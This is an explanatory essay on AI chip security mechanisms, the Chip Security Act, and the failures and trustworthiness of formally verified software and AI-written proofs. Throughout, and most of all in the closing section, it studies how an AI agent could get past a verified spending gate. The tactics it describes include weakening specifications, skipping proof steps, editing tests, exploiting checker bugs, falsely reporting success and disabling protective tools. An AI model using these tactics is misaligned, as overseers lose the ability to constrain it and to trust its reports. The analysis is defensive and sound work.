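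A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed answer. If the answer takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server. An answer within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server there, however good its connection. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy.

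The check locates whatever holds the secret key. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the signals and send the chip to China. Licences and guarantee processors have the same weakness, which is why the proposals emphasize the enclosure so heavily.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a chip's enclosure could respond to a physical attack. A fine conducting mesh surrounds the chip, and a circuit with its own battery constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the enclosure reacts. Erasing the keys is enough to protect secrets, but to stop the attacker from using the chip without its rules, the enclosure must also destroy the chip, perhaps by discharging a capacitor into it. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of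 heat from a single chip without leaving a gap for a probe.

Companies already sell such enclosures for small devices that hold keys. In 2025 four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the American standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. *Technical Options* nevertheless judges that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available. It is unclear how much effort each chip would take, which matters because an attack that takes a month in a laboratory might be worthwhile for one stolen model but not for 10,000 smuggled chips.

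| Mechanism | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclaves with remote attestation | On sale, including on Nvidia's AI chips, though Nvidia does not claim that its Hopper chips resist sophisticated physical attacks |
| CHERI processors | Arm's Morello is a prototype; the first small CHERIoT chips exist |
| Location checks | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips; Nvidia has its own tracking technology |
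| Expiring usage licences | Intel sells some processors with licensed features; for limiting AI work, a proposal |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small key-holding devices, not for AI chips |
| Guarantee processors | A concept |

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect what a user intends to do with a model's output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a program for security flaws. Such a model does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The rules would also constrain only the largest AI projects, because people will always be able to find some ordinary chips.

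### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The bill deals with where chips are rather than what they compute. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached a prohibited user.

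This does not have to involve new hardware. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee allowed regular inspections or certificates from American companies as alternatives to signals from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the same three options in the version under discussion in November 2026.

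The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro was indicted over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed had agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress had not yet passed that text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

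The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer questions about his account. But at the end of November it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its own chip-tracking technology. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though nobody has shown that the technology would withstand a smuggler using an interposer.

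### Surveillance and central control

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that a mandatory location feature gives attackers a new way into every chip that has it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

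The campaigners have the better case on privacy if the check is simple, because it reveals only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of the server, and nothing about the chip's work. The security objection is stronger, because any code that answers outside messages can contain a flaw, and this code would run on millions of valuable chips. The code could be a good candidate for formal verification, since it only has to read a number and sign it. Armed forces may also object to revealing even rough locations. Harack and colleagues suggest designs that monitor the hardware closely on site while hiding the site's location from outsiders.

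A guarantee processor could do more harm if misused, because it can read everything that enters or leaves the chip and may be able to block it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of these processors would have significant potential for abuse. They propose that the design should be open for anyone to inspect and that several major states should have to approve every rule. A system that only reports, and enforces nothing, would give states no new power to coerce. They also argue that if governments come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, they will impose oversight anyway, probably in a more intrusive form.

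Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a bad rule, but it can make it easier to shut every chip down. Under the proposal, a chip might have to install a signed update every three months or stop working. Suppose five states hold keys. If any three can sign an update, it takes three states to change the rules and three to block an update. If all five must sign, no state can have a rule forced on it, but any one of them could halt every chip within three months by withholding its signature. Petrie and colleagues list permanently permitted uses among the possible basic rules, which would reduce this threat if chips could continue those uses without an update. They would also keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

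## Where have verified systems failed?

Every proof described so far leaves something out, such as seL4's assembly code or the way a chip's power use varies with its data. Several groups have tested how much these omissions matter by searching for faults in verified software.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep the same data on several computers, so that a service survives if one of them crashes. In two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, the computers follow a protocol for agreeing on the order of requests, so that the group behaves like a single machine. The third, Chapar, guarantees only that nobody sees an effect before its cause, such as a reply before the message it answers.

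The researchers read the code and specifications and checked each system for bugs known from other systems. They also ran the programs while a tool repeated network messages, interrupted disk writes and caused other faults that occur on real computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the unproved code that connects the proved part of a system to the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

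They also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in how the systems carry out their protocols and found none, but they counted 12 such mistakes in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each. Those four are finished products with many features and many users to report bugs, so the totals are not comparable. Three verified research systems are also a small sample. Still, these protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs seem to have prevented such mistakes where they applied.

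### Random tests of compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) made a closer comparison in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by giving proved and unproved software the same tests. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably at fault. Csmith has to avoid programs whose output depends on the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined or the 52 it leaves unspecified, because correct compilers may disagree about those.

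Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. Csmith found six bugs in the front end, which reads the source code and was unproved at the time. It found two more that came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, along with a handful of crashes. But it found no bugs in the middle end, which rearranges a program to make it faster and was covered by the proofs, although it found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers.

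CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end, partly in response to these reports. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case where the version under development in early 2011 produced wrong machine code.

CompCert may still have had bugs that Csmith could not find. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a test generator stops finding bugs once it has exhausted the kinds of program it can write. Csmith had apparently reached that point with GCC and LLVM, and other methods then found many more bugs in both. It also never generated some common features of C, such as floating-point numbers. The comparison between compilers is stronger evidence for CompCert than the six years, because the same generator, with the same limits, found middle-end bugs in every other compiler tested.

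### Unproved code next to proved code

Most of the known failures happened in unverified code around the verified part. Verdi's server, for example, used line breaks and spaces to tell where one command ended and the next began, but did not check whether a client's text contained any. Fonseca and colleagues asked to read an entry whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server carried out both commands. After that, clients received replies that belonged to other requests.

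If a payment gate used this format to pass approved payments to the bank, an agent could hide a second payment in the reference line of the first. The gate would count only the first, and the proof that its total never exceeds 100 euros would still be valid. Fonseca and colleagues suggest sending the length of each piece of text before the text itself, so that nothing inside the text can be read as a separator.

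Another of Verdi's bugs affected restarts. The server periodically saved a snapshot of its data and read it back after a crash. If it couldn't open the file, it assumed that no snapshot existed and answered as if it had received no requests before the crash. Having too many files open on the computer was enough to cause this. A payment gate with this fault could restart with a total of zero. An agent on the same computer could try to cause that by opening thousands of files and then crashing the gate.

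AI agents have begun to search for such gaps. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code had been proved correct, then let the agent attack it. The agent ran 16 programs that fed the library altered files, making nearly 106 million attempts in about 19 hours.

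A search for bugs in lean-zip found no memory errors in its own code, but it did find two faults outside what had been proved. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This part took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop.

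The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, just as 290 wrapped round to 34 in the broken payment gate. The runtime then read data from the file into a 23-byte space and overwrote the memory after it. Lean (2026) confirmed the error in the notes for version 4.29.1, which fixed it on 14 April.

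kirancodes.me considers the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the remarkable result and credits verification for it. But Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved anything about. The compression theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker can send any file at all. The test is better evidence about where an AI agent finds faults than about how many the proofs prevented.

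### Defects in seL4

seL4's own records show the same division over a longer period. The notes for version 13.0.0 from seL4 (2024), for version 14.0.0 from seL4 (2025) and for version 16.0.0 from seL4 (2026) list seven defects that affect security.

| Fixed in | What could happen | Affected settings | Did a proof cover the faulty part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | A program crashes the kernel through a virtual processor that is not attached to any program | Arm with several cores, hosting virtual machines | No |
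| 13.0.0 | A program crashes the kernel with a cache request for memory it cannot write to | 64-bit Arm, not hosting virtual machines | Not in 2024 |
| 13.0.0 | Old data remains visible in memory that the kernel has cleared | Some Arm processors | No, the proofs assume correct cache handling |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | A program crashes the kernel because of faulty records about virtual processors | x86, hosting virtual machines | No |
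| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A virtual machine and the program that manages it take over the kernel | 64-bit x86, hosting virtual machines | No |
| 16.0.0 | A program crashes the kernel with a cache request for memory that is no longer mapped | 32-bit Arm, including proved settings | No, the proofs assume correct cache handling |
| 16.0.0 | One virtual machine's operating system overwrites a register value that belongs to another's | Arm hosting virtual machines, including proved settings | No, the proofs assume correct switching between programs |

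None of the seven contradicts a theorem about seL4. Four occurred only in settings that no proof covered at the time, and three involved work with the hardware that the proofs assume to be correct.

How serious a defect is depends on what the kernel protects. seL4's developers explained on their mailing list that the two crashes fixed in 2024 would normally only halt the kernel. If that happened in the payment gate, no money would leave the account, but in the mission computer of DARPA's helicopter, the pilots would have to take over.

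The takeover on x86 is much worse because it lets an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers. The virtual machine could not do this without help from the program that manages it. An agent inside the virtual machine would first have to break into that program, which is usually not formally verified either.

The agent's permissions matter too. To cause the crash on 32-bit Arm, a program needs capabilities for arranging memory, and the standard tools for building seL4 systems don't give those to ordinary components. If a firm had given its agent's compartment only a message channel to the gate, the agent couldn't have caused this crash, even before anyone knew about the defect.

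### False assumptions about the machine and the network

The last two defects in the table are the most worrying for a firm that deliberately chose a proved configuration. Despite seL4's integrity theorem, a virtual machine on a real Arm processor could change a value in another virtual machine if it acted at exactly the right moment. The theorem assumed that the kernel saves and restores every register correctly when it switches between programs, but the kernel mishandled one of them. The fault had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0.

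CompCert's two PowerPC bugs had a similar cause. A PowerPC instruction that reserves memory stores the amount in 16 bits, which can't hold a number below −32,768, but CompCert produced one with −44,432. Its model of the processor left out this limit, so the proof was sound for a processor with wider instructions than the real one. The developers had left the limit out because they expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so nobody got a wrong program.

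Chapar's algorithm was designed for a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the program sent its messages in a way that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one. If the gate had this fault and a firm lowered its agent's cap from 100 euros to 10, a second copy of the message that set the old cap would raise it to 100 again.

Proofs also commonly assume that there is enough memory. One function in Verdi, which a tool had generated from proved code, crashed after another computer in the group fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct but needed more working memory than the computer had set aside for it.

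Engineers often accept assumptions like these because they rarely fail in normal use. That is a poor reason when the tool has to withstand an agent, because an agent that knows about an assumption can try to make it fail. For instance, it can send half a million requests, or repeat a network message if it has network access. A gate's developers should therefore ask whether the agent can influence whether each assumption holds, as well as how often it fails by accident. The same question applies to the Rowhammer attacks on memory.

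### Wrong or missing specifications

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, even though networks sometimes repeat messages and clients often resend requests that get no answer. IronFleet's program did recognise and ignore repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. A gate proved against such a specification could pay the same invoice twice.

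The developers confirmed the gap, which they had already known about, but didn't regard it as a bug. They had promised that the group behaves like a single machine, and by their definition that promise did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The researchers replied that most people who build on such a system would expect the requirement to hold. The gap is dangerous because both positions are reasonable. seL4's developers likewise caution that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover.

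The other specification bug was in an example program that came with Chapar. The program should have checked that once a post says "Uploaded", the photo it refers to exists. Instead, after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post was not empty. Like PocketFlow's rule about an empty list, this check could never fail.

An agent is least likely to be noticed if it gets past the gate through a gap in the specification, because the gate still does everything it was proved to do and raises no alarm. One defence is to look for such gaps by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes such changes at random. In three of IronFleet's functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection against repeated requests but still passed verification.

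AI models may also help find mistaken rules, which a verifier accepts as given. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), which reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, suggests that language models are good at noticing rules that no sensible person could have intended. This is only a reader's opinion, but it seems plausible. An agent looking for a way past the gate could use the same ability.

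### Faulty verification tools

IronFleet's build tool sent each file to the verifier and parsed the verifier's report. If the solver Z3 crashed, the report contained one line that listed no errors and then another that mentioned the crash, but the tool stopped parsing after the first. The copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet was packaged with the wrong libraries and couldn't start, so every program passed, including one asserting that false is true. Another fault made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it.

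Both faults came from treating the absence of an error message as a success, not from the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly testing that the tools reject false statements. This would have caught the build tool's fault immediately.

The core of a checker can be wrong too. Openwall (2026) describes a fault in Lean's kernel that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault that let a bogus proof appear as checked.

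For most software, faults like these matter only if the programmers also make a mistake that the verifier should have caught. They matter far more if the agent supplies the proof, as in the travel contract, because the agent can look for an input that makes the checker crash or otherwise malfunction. The gate should treat a crash, a timeout or an unreadable report as a rejection.

### What the failures say about proof

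Verified software can still fail in ways its proofs don't cover, though some people describe it as if nothing could go wrong. According to kirancodes.me, lean-zip was presented as verified from end to end, although the part that reads archives had no theorems. Andronick, who helped prove seL4 correct, tells users that "verified" doesn't mean zero bugs, since every proof has assumptions and a limited scope. An agent that can search for a day may need only one bug outside that scope to get past the check.

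The proofs still gave substantial protection against programming errors. A single error can break a security rule in ordinary software, but in proved code it can break a proved rule only if the specification, the verifier or an assumption is also wrong in a way that hides that error. IronFleet's specification had a gap concerning repeated requests, but nobody got a wrong result because the programmers had handled those requests correctly.

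Extending a proof also tends to expose faults in the code it newly covers. Two people independently found an error in how seL4 handles the timers of virtual machines, one of them while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm. seL4's developers say they found a number of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0 while working on further proofs. Many of the remaining assumptions could eventually be proved too. The seL4 Foundation notes that at least two research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and that its own developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. The difficulty is combining these results into one proof.

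The seL4 Foundation says that a proof narrows down the code people need to check, and this is true of the distributed systems too. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines. They built tests for just those parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests may do less well on new ones. A published list of assumptions also helps an attacker narrow the search, but a capable agent could probably work out most of the list from the code.

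A proof therefore helps less against an agent when it leaves out more code. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three distributed systems, and was the only one where the researchers found no bugs in the connecting code. For the payment gate, the connecting code might be a hundred lines that read a request, store the day's total and contact the bank. If this code can't read the stored total after a restart, it should refuse every payment until someone has checked the account.

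## Can AI write the proofs, and can people trust them?

Developers usually leave code unproved because proving it costs too much. seL4's builders estimate that they could repeat their work on 7,500 lines of C in less than 10 person-years. At that rate, the hundred lines that connect the payment gate to its disk and the bank would take an expert up to seven weeks. A bank could afford that, but a small firm probably couldn't. Linux's 40 million lines would take around 50,000 person-years.

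Other projects also needed proofs much longer than their programs. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) cites 13 lines of proof per line of program for CertiKOS, another proved kernel. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run, and reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 to 1. The ratio is high partly because the proofs cover two kinds of processor and include the machine code. The first version had a ratio of 45 to 1, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added features that make the engine's output run faster.

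Few people had the skill or patience for formal verification, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls "a discipline of the devoted few". Anyone who changes a proved program also has to repair its proof, so the method suits kernels that rarely change better than products that change every week.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had taken four weeks to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging app. The system, AlphaProof Code, worked on libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption protocol. WhatsApp and Google Messages base their encryption on the same protocol.

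Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the steps the team took. The team first chose what to cover and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications or proofs. Agents then defined in Lean how a 64-bit Arm processor carries out its instructions and how a Linux program uses memory and system calls. Next, the team and its agents wrote the specifications. The agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to connect the compiled library, instruction by instruction, to the processor and program definitions. Because the proof is about the compiled library, nobody has to trust the compiler.

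The theorems cover two parts of the protocol, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. One lets two people set up a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The other keeps changing the keys, so that someone who steals a key can't read earlier messages and may lose access to later ones. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. A mistake in those lines could make the proofs apply to a machine that differs from the real one, as happened when CompCert's model of the PowerPC left out a limit.

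ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. If "codebase" means the 6.5 million lines of Lean, that is about 65,000 lines, which is still a lot for people to read.

The theorems assume, rather than prove, what the basic cryptographic components do. They also don't cover the rest of the Signal app, where code could copy messages before encrypting them without invalidating the proofs. The researchers verified a Linux build with some scaffolding around it, and an iPhone runs a different build, so their claim to have verified "the exact code running on devices" is slightly overstated.

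The project found no new flaws in the parts it examined. To check that the method could distinguish secure code from insecure code, the team put back two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. Each time, the system produced a proof that the altered version was insecure. That is much better evidence of a flaw than a failure to prove the code secure, because a prover that isn't good enough can also fail on secure code. But the team tested only two bugs and knew about both in advance.

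It is also hard to say how much cheaper the proofs were. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to reveal the cost. The researchers acknowledged a head start from Signal Shot's earlier proofs about smaller parts of the code. Signal Shot is a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. We can conclude from the four weeks that AI can greatly shorten this kind of work, but we don't know whether a small firm could pay for it.

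### Scores and other projects

In mid-2025, AI systems were still bad at writing programs with proofs of correctness from scratch. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems. For each problem, the AI had to write a specification equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it met the specification. Every method tested did poorly.

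Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* now claims that the company's system scores 100% on Verina, another benchmark of verified programming, and 94% on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, which concerns real software. It reports 96.8% and 69% for a rival system, Aristotle. The company is evaluating its own product, but even the rival's score on Verina leaves little room for improvement. CLEVER is still a more relevant test for someone who wants a gate, because the specification is part of the task.

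Projects outside the benchmarks show similar results. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic prover. According to a summary of the paper, the agents produced 77,700 lines of code, and the prover proved 49,280 separate conditions. Supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand would have. The proofs still failed to catch several critical defects.

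*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the formally verified compiler CompCert from Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) to Lean in six weeks. This was easier than starting from scratch, since CompCert's developers had already worked out what to prove and how.

Some obstacles have little to do with the AI models. *Signal Shot Pre-Launch*, on the website of Lean's inventor Leonardo de Moura, argues that the barrier is now the platform's readiness rather than AI capability. Many verifiers turn a program and its specification into formulas to prove, as proof-carrying code does. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, acknowledged in June that this step had not yet scaled in proof assistants. AlphaProof Code suggests that a well-funded team can now overcome this problem for one library.

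### Conditions for accepting an AI's proof

A proof checker lets people accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but only if the writer can't change the statement being proved. Suppose an agent has written the broken payment gate, in which 90 plus 200 wraps round to 34, and is trying to get it certified.

The agent could add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, saying that sums of 8-bit numbers never wrap. The checker would then accept the rest of the proof. Proof systems also have commands that let a developer skip a step and return to it later, such as `sorry` in Lean and Isabelle or `assume` in Verus, a verifier for Rust. A finished proof must not contain them. The firm therefore has to check which axioms the theorem depends on and reject any that it hasn't approved.

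The agent could instead add a condition to the theorem: "if every request is for at most 100 euros, the total paid never exceeds 100". This is true even of the broken gate, because with at most 100 euros spent and at most 100 requested, the sum can't exceed 200, which fits in 8 bits. The proof needs no extra axioms, and the theorem looks almost right, but it doesn't cover a request for 200 euros.

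*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) presents a way to find such conditions. It formalises results from statistics in 80,700 lines of Lean. An audit classifies each condition in the main theorems as stated in the original source, implied by it, needed in Lean for technical reasons, or unsupported. A firm could audit its gate the same way by checking where the 100-euro condition came from.

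Finally, the agent could prove one theorem and present it as another, for instance by redefining a symbol. A tool called comparator guards against this. People put the theorem they want and the definitions it uses in a separate file, and comparator checks that the finished proof proves exactly that theorem. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) used it for a long proof in mathematical analysis. A reader who trusts Lean's standard library of mathematics has to read only 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole, to know what the project proved. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* runs comparator automatically on the proofs that AI systems submit.

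### When the checker is wrong

These precautions all assume that the checker accepts only valid proofs, but in July 2026 Lean's checker accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It came from Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification who had worked with AI. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's Lean code purported to prove that some number never reaches 1, without naming one.

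The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) that Kumar, while examining objections, then found that the same method made Lean accept a proof of "false", from which anything follows. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, cut the code down to a small example and reported it on 28 July. When a data type was defined in terms of other data types, the kernel sometimes failed to check one of the inputs to the definition. The developers had a fix ready about an hour after the report and released it the same day.

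The quick repair is reassuring, but people examined this proof closely because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that a payment gate enforces its cap would not attract that attention, and the firm could rely on it for years without anyone questioning it.

Independent checkers help here. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The article is about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the AI model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, so people can't realistically check it by hand. Gates could require several checkers to agree, as the travel contract does.

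Separate checkers can still share a mistake if their programmers worked from the same faulty description of the rules. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents two checkers for each format that solvers use for their answers, and proves both checkers correct. However, both proofs use the same specification, so an error in it could affect both checkers.

### Knowing what the theorem means

The AlphaProof Code researchers wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* about the start-ups that now want to verify ordinary software. Someone must first specify how the software should behave, and for most software nobody has done so.

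Cryptography is a fairly easy case because published standards already describe most of what the code should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project to verify code against such standards in the cryptographic library in Windows. Even so, AI models can get a definition badly wrong. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) used AI agents to formalise methods by which two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. In one early version, the key depended on Alice's data and Bob's data combined, although neither of them had both. A theorem about this method could be valid but useless, because nobody could carry the method out. The mistake broke none of Lean's rules, so a human reader had to find it.

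Human readers miss defects in theorems too. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) covers programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain. Agents wrote every proof, and the author checked the theorems by reading them, expanding their definitions and asking the agents to explain. Two kinds of theorem were still defective. One matched recorded answers to a program's requests by the content of each request and ignored their order, so a transaction could use the wrong balances. The other made a false assumption about a related program. The author repaired both but found no satisfactory way to make sure that no other defects remained.

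A description in ordinary language can also differ from the theorem. In September, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper and a checked Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A firm could similarly have a sound proof about one gate and a summary that describes a different gate.

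### Testing a specification

If a specification is too long to read with confidence, people can test it, for example by deliberately adding mistakes to the program and checking whether the proof fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. The old Signal bugs served the same purpose. This method can only find gaps near the mistakes somebody thinks to try. The blockchain project ran similar tests and still could not tell whether each theorem was the right one to prove.

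A related method is to submit false claims and see whether any pass. *PCM* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents exchange messages with evidence that a program can check, and tests it with hundreds of messages, many of them deliberate lies. The lies exposed three faults. In one, a program fetched the web address `0127.0.0.1`. The specification followed an old convention in which a leading zero marks a base-8 number, so it read 0127 as 87. The test computer ignored the zero and connected to 127.0.0.1. The checker therefore certified a false claim that the program had contacted 87.0.0.1.

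Another fault affected payments. The checker confirmed that somebody had approved a payment, but left the recipient to compare the amounts. A recipient that relied on the checker's verdict alone accepted an approval for $5 as permission to pay $50. The developers corrected the specification and both of their checking programs. Few people would have found the base-8 problem by reading, so finding such faults seems a particularly good use of an AI model told to cheat.

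Another possible check is to compare specifications that two authors wrote separately. *FCP* (2026) gives mixed evidence on this approach. It compares AI-written programs with formal versions of the same requirements written by separate formalizers. For one program, which handles gift cards, both formalizers misread the requirements in the same way. The AI-written code was proved to meet every requirement under both readings, so nothing revealed the mistake. Comparing specifications is most likely to catch careless slips, but it can easily miss an error caused by a misleading sentence in the requirements, particularly if both authors are AI models with similar training.

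*FCP* also measures what proof adds to testing if the requirements are right. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed very large sets of tests, the proofs confirmed 1,517 in full and 11 up to a size limit, and 7 failed. Some of the failures involved a program that hides most of a card number. One deliberately faulty version of it accepted superscript digits such as ², which none of the 131,613 tests included.

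Another way to test a specification is to work out what it should imply and try to prove it. For example, the useless specification of the payment gate requires only that *spent* stays between 0 and 100. It should imply that nobody can pay 200 euros when 90 have already been spent. That can't be proved, because the specification doesn't mention payments, and the failed attempt would show the owner what is missing.

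The expected results must be demanding enough to rule out useless programs. Lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, is easy to understand, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. To rule out such a program, one would also have to prove that the compressed files follow the standard format, or at least that some of them are smaller. There is less evidence for this method than for the others, and it consists mostly of single cases like these.

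Developers can also avoid writing a new specification by reusing something people already rely on. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which starts from the small programs that developers write to feed random inputs to a library. It proves that for every input under 64 megabytes, the library finishes without a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs typically run to 600,000 lines of Rocq, but people hardly need to read them. This kind of proof would have caught a gate that crashes on a malformed request, but it would have caught one that pays 290 euros without crashing only if the developer had already written a check for that.

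### An AI with an interest in the result

The mistakes so far look accidental. But the firm might ask an AI agent to write the gate that will limit that agent or another copy of the same model. If the agent would benefit in some way from a weak gate, it could deliberately build one.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes that any of its agents might do this. They could weaken a specification until it means nothing, skip steps in the proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker, or report a success that never happened. The project therefore accepts a specification only after a person has reviewed it, then freezes it so that agents can't change it. The project acknowledges two weaknesses. The reviewer can approve a wrong specification, which is then frozen. The tools that protect the specification also run under the agents' own account, so an agent could deliberately disable them. Anderson's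 requirement that a gate be tamper-proof also applies to the tools that certify it. The firm should keep the specification and the checker on a computer that the agent can't write to.

The first weakness is harder to remove. An agent that wanted more freedom to spend could propose a short, provable spending rule that doesn't mention currency, so that it could pay in pounds. A careless agent might write the same rule. The owner can't tell from the text which kind of agent wrote it, but if she notices the omission, she can correct it either way. PocketFlow's empty rule passed Dafny's checks, and there was no sign that the model intended it.

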